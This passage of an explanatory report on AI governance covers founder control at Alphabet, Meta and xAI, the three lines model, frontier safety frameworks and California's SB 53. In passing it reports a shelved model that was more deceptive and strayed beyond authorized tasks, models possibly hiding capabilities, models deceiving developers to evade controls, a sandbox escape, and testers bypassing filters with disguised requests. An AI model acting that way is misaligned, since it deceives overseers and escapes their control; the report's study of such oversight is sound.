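The founders have both votes and a financial stake. In the example, a founder with 1.4% of the company can expect to gain about $70 million from the release. If the founder gives away 80% of the stock, their own expected gain falls to $14 million. The pledge therefore weakens the personal incentive to take the risk but does not remove it. If the founder cares about the charities, the pledge may not weaken the incentive much, because the other $56 million would go to them.

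## Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Founders hold a majority of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI lab Google DeepMind. Neither company has a separate body to protect its mission, whereas Anthropic's founders share control with a trust that elects most of the board. Elon Musk's control of the AI developer xAI was simpler because he was its only director.

### How ten-vote shares add up to a majority

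Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B. Meta has only one-vote and ten-vote shares, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all the ten-vote shares.

The table uses share counts from April 2026 in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Zuckerberg's votes come from *Meta AGM Results*, a blog post on the company's 2026 annual meeting.

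| | Page | Brin | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-vote shares | 389 million | 359 million | 342 million |
| Votes they carry | 3.89 billion | 3.59 billion | 3.42 billion |
| All votes in the company | 14.18 billion | 14.18 billion | 5.62 billion |
| Share of the votes | 27.4% | 25.3% | 60.8% |
| Ten-vote shares as a portion of the whole company | 3.2% | 3.0% | 13.5% |

Page and Brin hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes through shares that make up 6.2% of the company. Their total ownership is larger because they also hold nonvoting stock. Brin had about 360 million Class C shares in February 2026, according to Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). These nonvoting shares bring his total stake to about 5.9%.

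Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so other shareholders would decide the outcome if the two disagreed. Class B shares convert to Class A shares when sold. If Brin sold all of his, Page's portion of the votes would rise to about 36%, still short of a majority.

Selling new shares could dilute Page and Brin's voting control, but very slowly. In June 2026 Alphabet sold $18 billion of stock to the public, partly to pay for AI infrastructure, and half the shares had no votes. Class B's share of the votes fell from 58.93% to 58.83%, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). At the sale price of about $355 a share, Alphabet would have to issue roughly $276 billion of voting stock to push the two founders below half of the votes, and it can issue nonvoting stock instead.

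This control extends to who sits on the board. Meta's shareholders re-elected John Elkann as a director in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote, but *Meta AGM Results* estimates that he would have received 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. It also estimates that a proposal for equal voting rights, which received 26.5%, would have received 85.2% without them. Both estimates assume that Zuckerberg voted as the board recommended.

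### Returns, age and control that expires

Dual-class shares have become much more common. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average over the previous 45 years was about 10%.

Investors in dual-class technology companies have mostly done well. Lichtenberg also cites Ritter's comparison of technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, dual-class companies outperformed those stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class companies underperformed by 2.4. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because investors are most eager to buy the most promising companies, and that demand lets founders insist on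 extra votes.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones over time. Dual-class companies started out with higher valuations, but the premium faded and, on average, became a discount six to nine years after listing. A plausible reason is that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, while the founder's power to block a change of leadership stays the same. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in 2018 that older companies with permanent founder control traded at a discount to those whose founders had agreed to an expiry date for their control.

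The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US pension funds and other investors, recommends that unequal voting rights end within seven years of a company going public. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have proposed phasing them out over a similar period. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, so both passed the seven-year mark long ago. Both have become very valuable, and a finding about average companies is weak evidence about them.

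Control can also expire when a founder dies, leaves the company or sells most of their stock. Anthropic's founder share, for example, lapses after enough founders leave.

All this evidence concerns returns to shareholders. An expiry date might harm AI safety, because it would pass control to investors who gain from the release of a dangerous model. In the example of the $500 billion developer, these investors would approve a release that costs society an expected $10 billion. A developer could avoid this by transferring the founders' extra votes to a mission guardian on the expiry date. It would then have a founder's judgment while it is young and an outside check once its models are more powerful.

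### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, thought that no single company should control the very powerful AI they hoped to build, and after the sale they spent years negotiating for more legal independence. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal form that nonprofits use.

The talks failed, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that they were over, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined organization.

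DeepMind had little bargaining power, since Google owned it and paid for its research. Page and Brin had enough votes to support a more independent structure, but Alphabet's directors would have struggled to explain to other shareholders why the company was giving up control of such a valuable asset. OpenAI and Anthropic had an easier task because they set up their oversight bodies before taking most of their investors' money, and a founder who wants outside oversight should likewise arrange it before selling the company.

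### Google's 2019 council and its present oversight

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI, including facial recognition and fairness. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her over her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before the first of the four meetings it had planned for that year.

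The council would have been a weak check even if it had survived, because Google chose the members and they could only give advice. The episode probably made such councils less attractive to other companies, since Google got more criticism for creating one badly than it would have for having none.

Today Alphabet's full board is responsible for AI strategy and risk. Seven of its ten members are independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which met once that year. The committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and covers AI only "as needed".

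Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee and its Audit Committee have the same three members and the same chair. One reason the G20/OECD Principles give for separate committees is that an audit committee can become overloaded. Alphabet's Audit Committee met 13 times in 2025, and the second committee adds a dedicated agenda but no extra directors to share the work.

Shareholders seeking formal AI oversight, including a church pension plan, complained that Alphabet had that same month removed civil and human rights from its committees' written responsibilities. The board replied that it already oversees those risks as a whole and that broad categories let committees respond as problems arise. This reply has some merit because Alphabet uses AI in almost everything it does, but a vague assignment makes it harder to establish afterwards which directors should have heard a warning.

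Below the board, Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams responsible for AI policy and responsible development. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal councils, one that reviews research and products and another, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that focuses on risks from artificial general intelligence. Employees sit on both councils, so the councils have expertise but are not independent of the company.

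Google's managers can also rewrite the standards that these bodies apply. In February 2025 the company removed from its AI Principles a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change, although a mission guardian might also have accepted it.

In June 2025, Meta replaced two board committees with one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy. According to Meta (2026), the chair of the risk and strategy committee receives an extra $25,000 a year, half of what the audit and privacy chair receives. The chairs of both earlier committees had received the higher amount. Fees are weak evidence, but they suggest that Meta expects the risk committee to do less work.

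### How xAI changed its form

Musk created xAI in Nevada in March 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. He said that large technology companies put profit ahead of safety and that he wanted to offer an alternative. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes xAI as a company with Musk as its only director and his personal money manager as its secretary.

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. Such a company must aim for "a material positive impact on society and the environment", which it assesses against an outside standard, and its directors must consider employees, customers and others as well as shareholders. Musk was the only director, so there was no independent director to object if he applied this duty badly.

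xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status by May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. The company had not announced the change, and Fan and Nguyen still called it a benefit corporation in an article published in spring 2025. Benefit status gives very little protection as a public commitment if a company can drop it without the public noticing.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, with shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Because Musk controlled both companies, Fan and Nguyen question whether anyone negotiated the price at arm's length and whether the deal was fair to both sets of shareholders. They also describe how Musk redirected thousands of AI chips to X and xAI from Tesla, a listed company in which he was only a minority shareholder. These conflicts mainly affect investors, but they show how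 few checks there were on Musk's decisions.

SpaceX, Musk's much larger rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had earlier told US communications regulators in a filing that Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. The merger would have changed those percentages but probably didn't threaten his control, because he controlled both companies. xAI had started less than three years earlier as a separate company with a legal duty to the public.

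Founder control also exists outside the United States. Chinese company records from 2024 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, held about 84% of the company through other firms. He needed no special shares because he had funded DeepSeek largely with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had few outside investors. The Chinese state is a stronger check on him than any shareholder. It requires companies to undergo a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, although those assessments focus heavily on political content.

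### A founder who can afford to wait

The argument for founder control is that someone has to be able to refuse investors' demands. Alphabet's board defends the ten-vote shares as protection from short-term pressure. If Page and Brin wanted to hold back the model in the example, other shareholders could complain about the lost $10 billion but could not replace the board.

Zuckerberg's control of Meta has let him keep spending on virtual reality even when many investors urged the company to spend less. Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on it since 2020. A founder with that much control could presumably also accept losses on that scale for the sake of safety.

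A founder may also have more to lose than other shareholders. If a release would raise the value of a $500 billion company by 2% but had a 1% chance of wiping it out, an investor with a small stake might reasonably take that bet. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would be risking everything to become 2% richer, and many people would refuse. Zuckerberg also has no annual target to hit, since he takes a salary of $1 and receives no bonus or new stock. But this caution protects the founder's fortune rather than the public, because a founder, like any other shareholder, can lose no more than the value of the stock. People who became rich by betting on one company may also be unusually fond of risk.

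Alphabet's board defends the company's voting structure by saying it lets managers "take calculated risks in furtherance of maximizing long-term returns". The same voting control lets the founders support either a risky project or a delay, and they alone decide which.

Founders still face some pressure. At the end of 2025, Meta employees held about 115 million shares that they would receive only if they stayed, worth about $72 billion at the price Meta used for directors' stock awards in mid-2025. These employees cannot vote Zuckerberg out, but they can leave for a competitor if a falling share price reduces their pay. In late 2022, after Meta's stock had fallen by about two-thirds in a year, Zuckerberg announced deep job cuts.

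The main argument against founder control is that nobody can correct a founder's mistake. Suppose a founder has a 90% chance of recognizing and blocking each dangerous model. Over ten such models, the chance that at least one is released is 65%. If a second body with the same skill also had a veto, and judged each model independently of the founder, that chance would fall to about 10%.

Real oversight bodies would not be fully independent, because they would rely on many of the same tests and managers. They would also block some safe models, and the public would lose the benefits. Even so, the calculation is a good reason to prefer a careful founder with a check to one without. Most founders who trust their own judgment will see less need for a check, so few create one voluntarily.

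### Fan and Nguyen's mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI Safety Committee on its board, which would take the choice away from founders. They argue that the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have produced conflicts without securing safety, and they cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024.

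The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other companies. It would:

- follow the risks and benefits of the company's AI, with help from inside and outside experts
- recommend rules for compliance to the full board
- require regular safety audits
- set up a system for holding managers to the rules

The proposed committee is based on the audit committee of a listed company, which oversees the accounts and handles complaints about them. Fan and Nguyen accept that the committee would cost start-ups money they would rather spend on AI models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

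This would have been a large improvement at xAI. Musk would have served with at least three other directors, each with a right to information and a legal duty to act on warnings. A committee that demanded regular audits would also have left a written record for courts and regulators.

But the proposal would not reduce the founder's voting power. A founder with a majority could choose the three experts and replace them at the next election, unless the law prevented it. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in start-ups, could publish a list of candidates, but those investors have their own reasons to want quick releases. The committee would also only recommend rules to the board and, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could not halt a model itself.

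State law is also a weak basis for the requirement. If Delaware adopted it, a founder could incorporate in Nevada, as Musk did. The proposal covers only start-ups, so it would not apply to Alphabet or Meta. A federal rule for every large AI developer would close both gaps. It could also stop the founder from dismissing committee members while they are reviewing a model.

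## Who decides inside the company: safety committees, risk officers and internal audit

A safety committee on the board can act only on the warnings that reach it, and it is not clear that any reached OpenAI's committee before the Hugging Face attack. Bank directors also depend on what employees tell them, and many banks handle this problem with the three lines model, in which some people are responsible for a risk, others challenge them, and independent auditors check both groups for the board.

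### The three lines model

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI developer could adopt the model.

| Line | Who does this at an AI developer | Job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Research and product leads, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer | Test the model, estimate the risk and reduce it | The chief executive and the board |
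| Risk function | The chief risk officer's team, with legal and compliance staff | Provide expertise and challenge the risk owners | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Internal audit | A permanent audit department | Check whether the other two are doing their jobs | The board's audit committee |

The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is. Internal audit here means a department independent of managers, not any check a company carries out on itself. Because the chief risk officer reports to a board committee as well as to the chief executive, a dispute over a model can reach the directors even if the chief executive would rather settle it privately.

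Schuett wants one executive to be responsible for the risk owners' work, because responsibility is easily diluted when two people share it. He advises large technology companies to add AI to the work of their existing risk and audit teams. Smaller developers usually had neither when he wrote, so they would have to create both.

### A dangerous test result moves up the company

Suppose the $500 billion developer from the earlier example finds that its new model can break into well-protected computer systems. Under the three lines model, the result might travel like this:

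1. The research lead records the result and puts the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 0.2%, because filters should block anyone who asks the model for help with an attack.
2. The chief risk officer's team repeats the test with better tools and gets past the filters by disguising its requests. It raises the estimate to 1% and reports both figures to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.
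3. Internal audit examines how the two teams reached their figures. It finds that the people who built the model also designed the research lead's tests, and that the risk team had only a week. It tells the audit committee that 1% is the better estimate but may still be too low.
4. The full board decides whether to release the model.

The risk team's challenge changes which decision is right for the public, who can expect to gain from the release at 0.2% but lose from it at 1%. Shareholders can expect to gain at either figure. The three lines give directors better information but don't change their ordinary duties to shareholders, so a board could read all three reports and still approve the release.

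They also don't stop managers from acting before the reports arrive. A company could fix this by letting the chief risk officer hold back a model until the board has met.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives four reasons to distrust a developer's own tests. The company may not test for some dangerous abilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The testers often built the model and want to release it. And a model might one day hide what it can do. Auditors could compare the company's list of tests with those of other developers, sit in on discussions of the results and hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security.

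Internal auditors could also check whether staff follow the company's frontier safety framework in substance. Pausing work on a model is extremely expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. But internal audit has weaknesses too, as Schuett acknowledges. It slows the company down, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. Few people are expert in both auditing and advanced AI.

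### Pay that rewards accurate reports

A company can tie pay to safety by taking back bonuses after an accident, but this does little to deter someone from risking a very unlikely disaster. If a research lead gets a $1 million bonus for releasing a model and would lose it only in a disaster, a 1% risk of disaster lowers the bonus's expected value by $10,000.

Tying the bonus to the quality of the research lead's reporting would work better. Suppose the research lead loses the bonus if internal audit finds that they understated a test result, and audit would catch this 30% of the time. The expected cost of understating the result is then $300,000. The company also doesn't have to wait for a disaster to find out whether the research lead was honest. However, staff might avoid running or recording tests that could embarrass them, so the auditors would need to look for missing tests as well as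 misleading reports.

The chief risk officer needs different terms of pay and dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on whether the decision is approved. A chief risk officer who holds a large stake in the company, or whom the chief executive can dismiss, does not meet this standard. The board's risk committee could set the officer's pay in cash and require its consent to any dismissal.

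### Little evidence that the model reduces risk

The three lines model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organization followed the model.

Schuett nevertheless found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is slightly better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and perceived risk may not match actual risk.

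Critics of the model in banking point out that the risk owners earn more by taking risks, while the risk function often lacks the independence and skills to challenge them. Another complaint is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The skills problem is probably worse at an AI developer, where the people who best understand a new model are usually those who built it.

Schuett's case for the model therefore relies on plausibility. A company that looks for gaps in its risk management will probably find some it would otherwise have missed. The model also costs very little compared with training an AI system, so AI developers have good reason to adopt it despite the limited evidence, but directors shouldn't treat its adoption as proof that a release is safe.

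### Who approves a release at three AI developers

The table summarizes the release procedures in three developers' frontier safety frameworks. The entries for Anthropic describe version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Its own staff, with outside experts when it chooses | Its own staff, with some outside input | Its own staff, with optional outside input |
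| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | Internal and outside reviewers, but no standing committee | Outside experts, if it consults them |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |
| Who can overrule | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The board, through its general power over managers | Alphabet's board, through its general power over managers |

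OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Leaders can also act without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decisions.

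In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws. The framework counts an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses as severe harm. Before a release, the company must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This record is useful because an auditor can later compare it with what happened. But the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. Leaders could still decide that a 1% chance of the disaster in the example was acceptable, even though it would cost 2,000 times the $1 billion threshold.

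OpenAI's risk function is harder to assess, because the company and the press disagree about how it is organized. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that separate leaders handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. These leaders report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Putting specialists in charge of each risk has advantages, but someone still has to notice dangers that fall between their areas, and that job now seems to belong mainly to Jain.

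Of the three companies' roles, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to a chief risk officer. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive approved decisions to train or release models, and the officer also oversaw compliance with the policy. The three lines model would separate these jobs, since someone who approves a release is badly placed to challenge it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision and the evidence for it before the release and could object, but the policy did not require their approval.

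Google DeepMind's procedure is the least clear. It has the two internal councils described earlier, but its framework does not specify which body decides or what happens if one objects. An engineer with a worrying test result would presumably know where to take it, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish afterwards who had ignored the warning.

Even a company with a clear procedure can relax its standards if a competitor is less careful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them judge their safeguards against what other developers do. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released something just as dangerous, its own release would add little risk. That could be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

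### How outsiders grade the frameworks

A 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues found broad expert support for many of the practices described here, when few developers had published a framework. Researchers can now compare the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria give equal weight to how companies identify risks, analyze them, reduce them and govern the whole process.

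A framework scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three areas. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%.

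| Governance criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | Microsoft, 50% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | G42, 90% |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 12% | Anthropic, 49% |

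OpenAI has a strong board committee but nobody it calls a risk officer, while Anthropic has a risk officer but no board committee for risk. Neither has a proper internal audit function, so directors at both companies lack an independent department to check the reports they receive. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. The low governance scores are harder to excuse because, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, companies could improve their governance by adopting practices that already exist, whereas some methods for analyzing AI risk may still need inventing.

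The grades measure written commitments, though, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance partly because its framework leaves out details about its internal councils. xAI scored 16%, yet it released its Grok 4 model without the published test results it had promised. Stelling and colleagues could judge only whether a framework described a company's processes, not whether those processes were any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance.

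Broader comparisons give different rankings. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, and the website AI Lab Watch rank Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it made more explicit commitments. The broader rankings also count safety research and published test results, so they are probably a better guide to a company's overall effort. The SaferAI grades are more useful for showing what a company has promised and who inside it is responsible.

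Evaluators with access to internal data can go further than either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 and concluded that the report understated how much the company's progress had sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An internal audit department could have challenged the August report before it was published.

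Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason, that the evidence could help other developers speed up, is plausible. But the managers whose report METR criticized presumably had a say in what to redact.

### OpenAI slows one model and shelves another

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models shows how a dangerous result can delay a release. In early August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model down. This followed a rule in the Frontier Governance Framework that allows OpenAI to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that it has.

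On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, and began rewriting its safety framework.

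Two weeks later, more tests had settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and judged that this supported the rating. The network had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were switched off, so the result is stronger evidence of what the models can do than of what a customer could get them to do.

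OpenAI's next decision concerned a model's behavior more than its abilities. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted Jain as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

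It is not clear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's procedure, the company's leaders would normally make it, perhaps on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the SSC could also have been involved. The threshold for passing is also unclear. The Frontier Governance Framework describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory", so the decision seems to have depended on judgment or on an internal standard that outsiders cannot see.

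GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a little longer for an upgrade. The system worked as intended if the newer model passed the tests its predecessor had failed, but shelving GPT-6.1 achieved much less if OpenAI changed the tests or the pass mark. It would also help to know whether OpenAI kept using the shelved model internally, where a deceptive model could still do harm.

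OpenAI has since moved toward earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

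### Anthropic delays a training run

Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

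Anthropic had no published obligation to delay. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, as Stelling and colleagues note. The delay was therefore its leaders' choice, and they could presumably shorten it as freely as they imposed it. Amodei took public responsibility as chief executive. It is unclear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

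Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

But the delay could be useful even if it barely postpones the model. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model. The delay also gives the company practice at stopping a large project when nothing has gone wrong, which might make it easier to stop one in an emergency. How much these benefits are worth depends on what Anthropic gets done by January.

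### A name, a date, a number and a stop

The four-part test from *Who Can Say No?* can be used to compare these decisions. It requires a name, a date, a number and a stop. The name must be a person's, not a committee's, and the date is when the arrangement took effect. Someone else must be able to measure the number, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. An independent observer should have watched the company use or test the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the test for standing arrangements, but it also works for single decisions.

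| | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic delays its next model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unclear; Saachi Jain explained the decision | Dario Amodei announced it and presumably made or approved it |
| Date | Known by September 28, before a planned October release | Announced November 30, with training due to start in January |
| Number | No known test score or pass mark | At least six weeks |
| Stop | Used, with no known independent observer | Used, with no known independent observer |

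Anthropic does better on the first three items. But OpenAI's decision may be stronger evidence of control, because managers gave up a nearly finished product after it failed a test. The items measure how clearly a decision is described, not how hard it was to make. The two delays that the SSC requested under Zico Kolter also meet some of the items, since the account names him and gives the number of delays, but it doesn't give dates.

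To fill the gaps, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary. In the example, the record would show that the board knew about the 1% estimate, and the research lead could not later claim that nobody had objected.

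Naming one person also carries risks. Companies could use that person as a scapegoat, or the person could refuse every difficult release to protect their reputation, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision by what that person knew at the time rather than by how it turned out. This is sensible but would be hard to do fairly after a disaster.

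They also want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Anthropic's 14-day wait moves in this direction, but it guarantees only time for checks, so if they take 20 days, the company can start using the model while important questions are still open. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead want the company to commit in advance to the checks it must finish before the next step.

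The hardest requirement for any developer to meet is oversight by an outsider with the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI developer that had described such an outsider. They contrast the evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing inside with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Even that power can fail if supervisors do not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

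## Laws on internal risk governance and employees who report danger

Until recently, a developer could ignore its own frontier safety framework without breaking any law. Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws differ most in whether anyone outside the company can stop a release and in how well they protect employees who report danger.

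### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A lab like xAI therefore counts as large through its owner, SpaceX, even if the lab earns little itself. A company that builds a dangerous model with less computing power is exempt. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

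The law does not specify how safe a model must be. It requires a large developer to describe how it:

- decides which capabilities are dangerous and reduces the risk from them
- reviews its tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- responds to serious incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including models that evade oversight
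- makes sure staff do all this, through "internal governance practices"

Only the last item is about corporate governance, and it is very open-ended. It does not require a board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit department. A developer could presumably comply by stating that its chief executive approves every release.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the managers of the $500 billion developer in the earlier example believed the chance of disaster was 1% but published 0.2%, they would break the law. They would comply if they published the 1% figure and released the model, as long as their framework allowed it.

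Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of the $10 billion the release would earn.

SB 53 may have more effect through Delaware's oversight duty, because a large developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law. A director who learns that managers skipped a test the framework promised therefore faces a legal problem as well as a safety one.

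But managers can avoid this by weakening the framework first. The law lets them change it at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

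### OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and a person is hurt or killed.
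- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

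At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that July's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.
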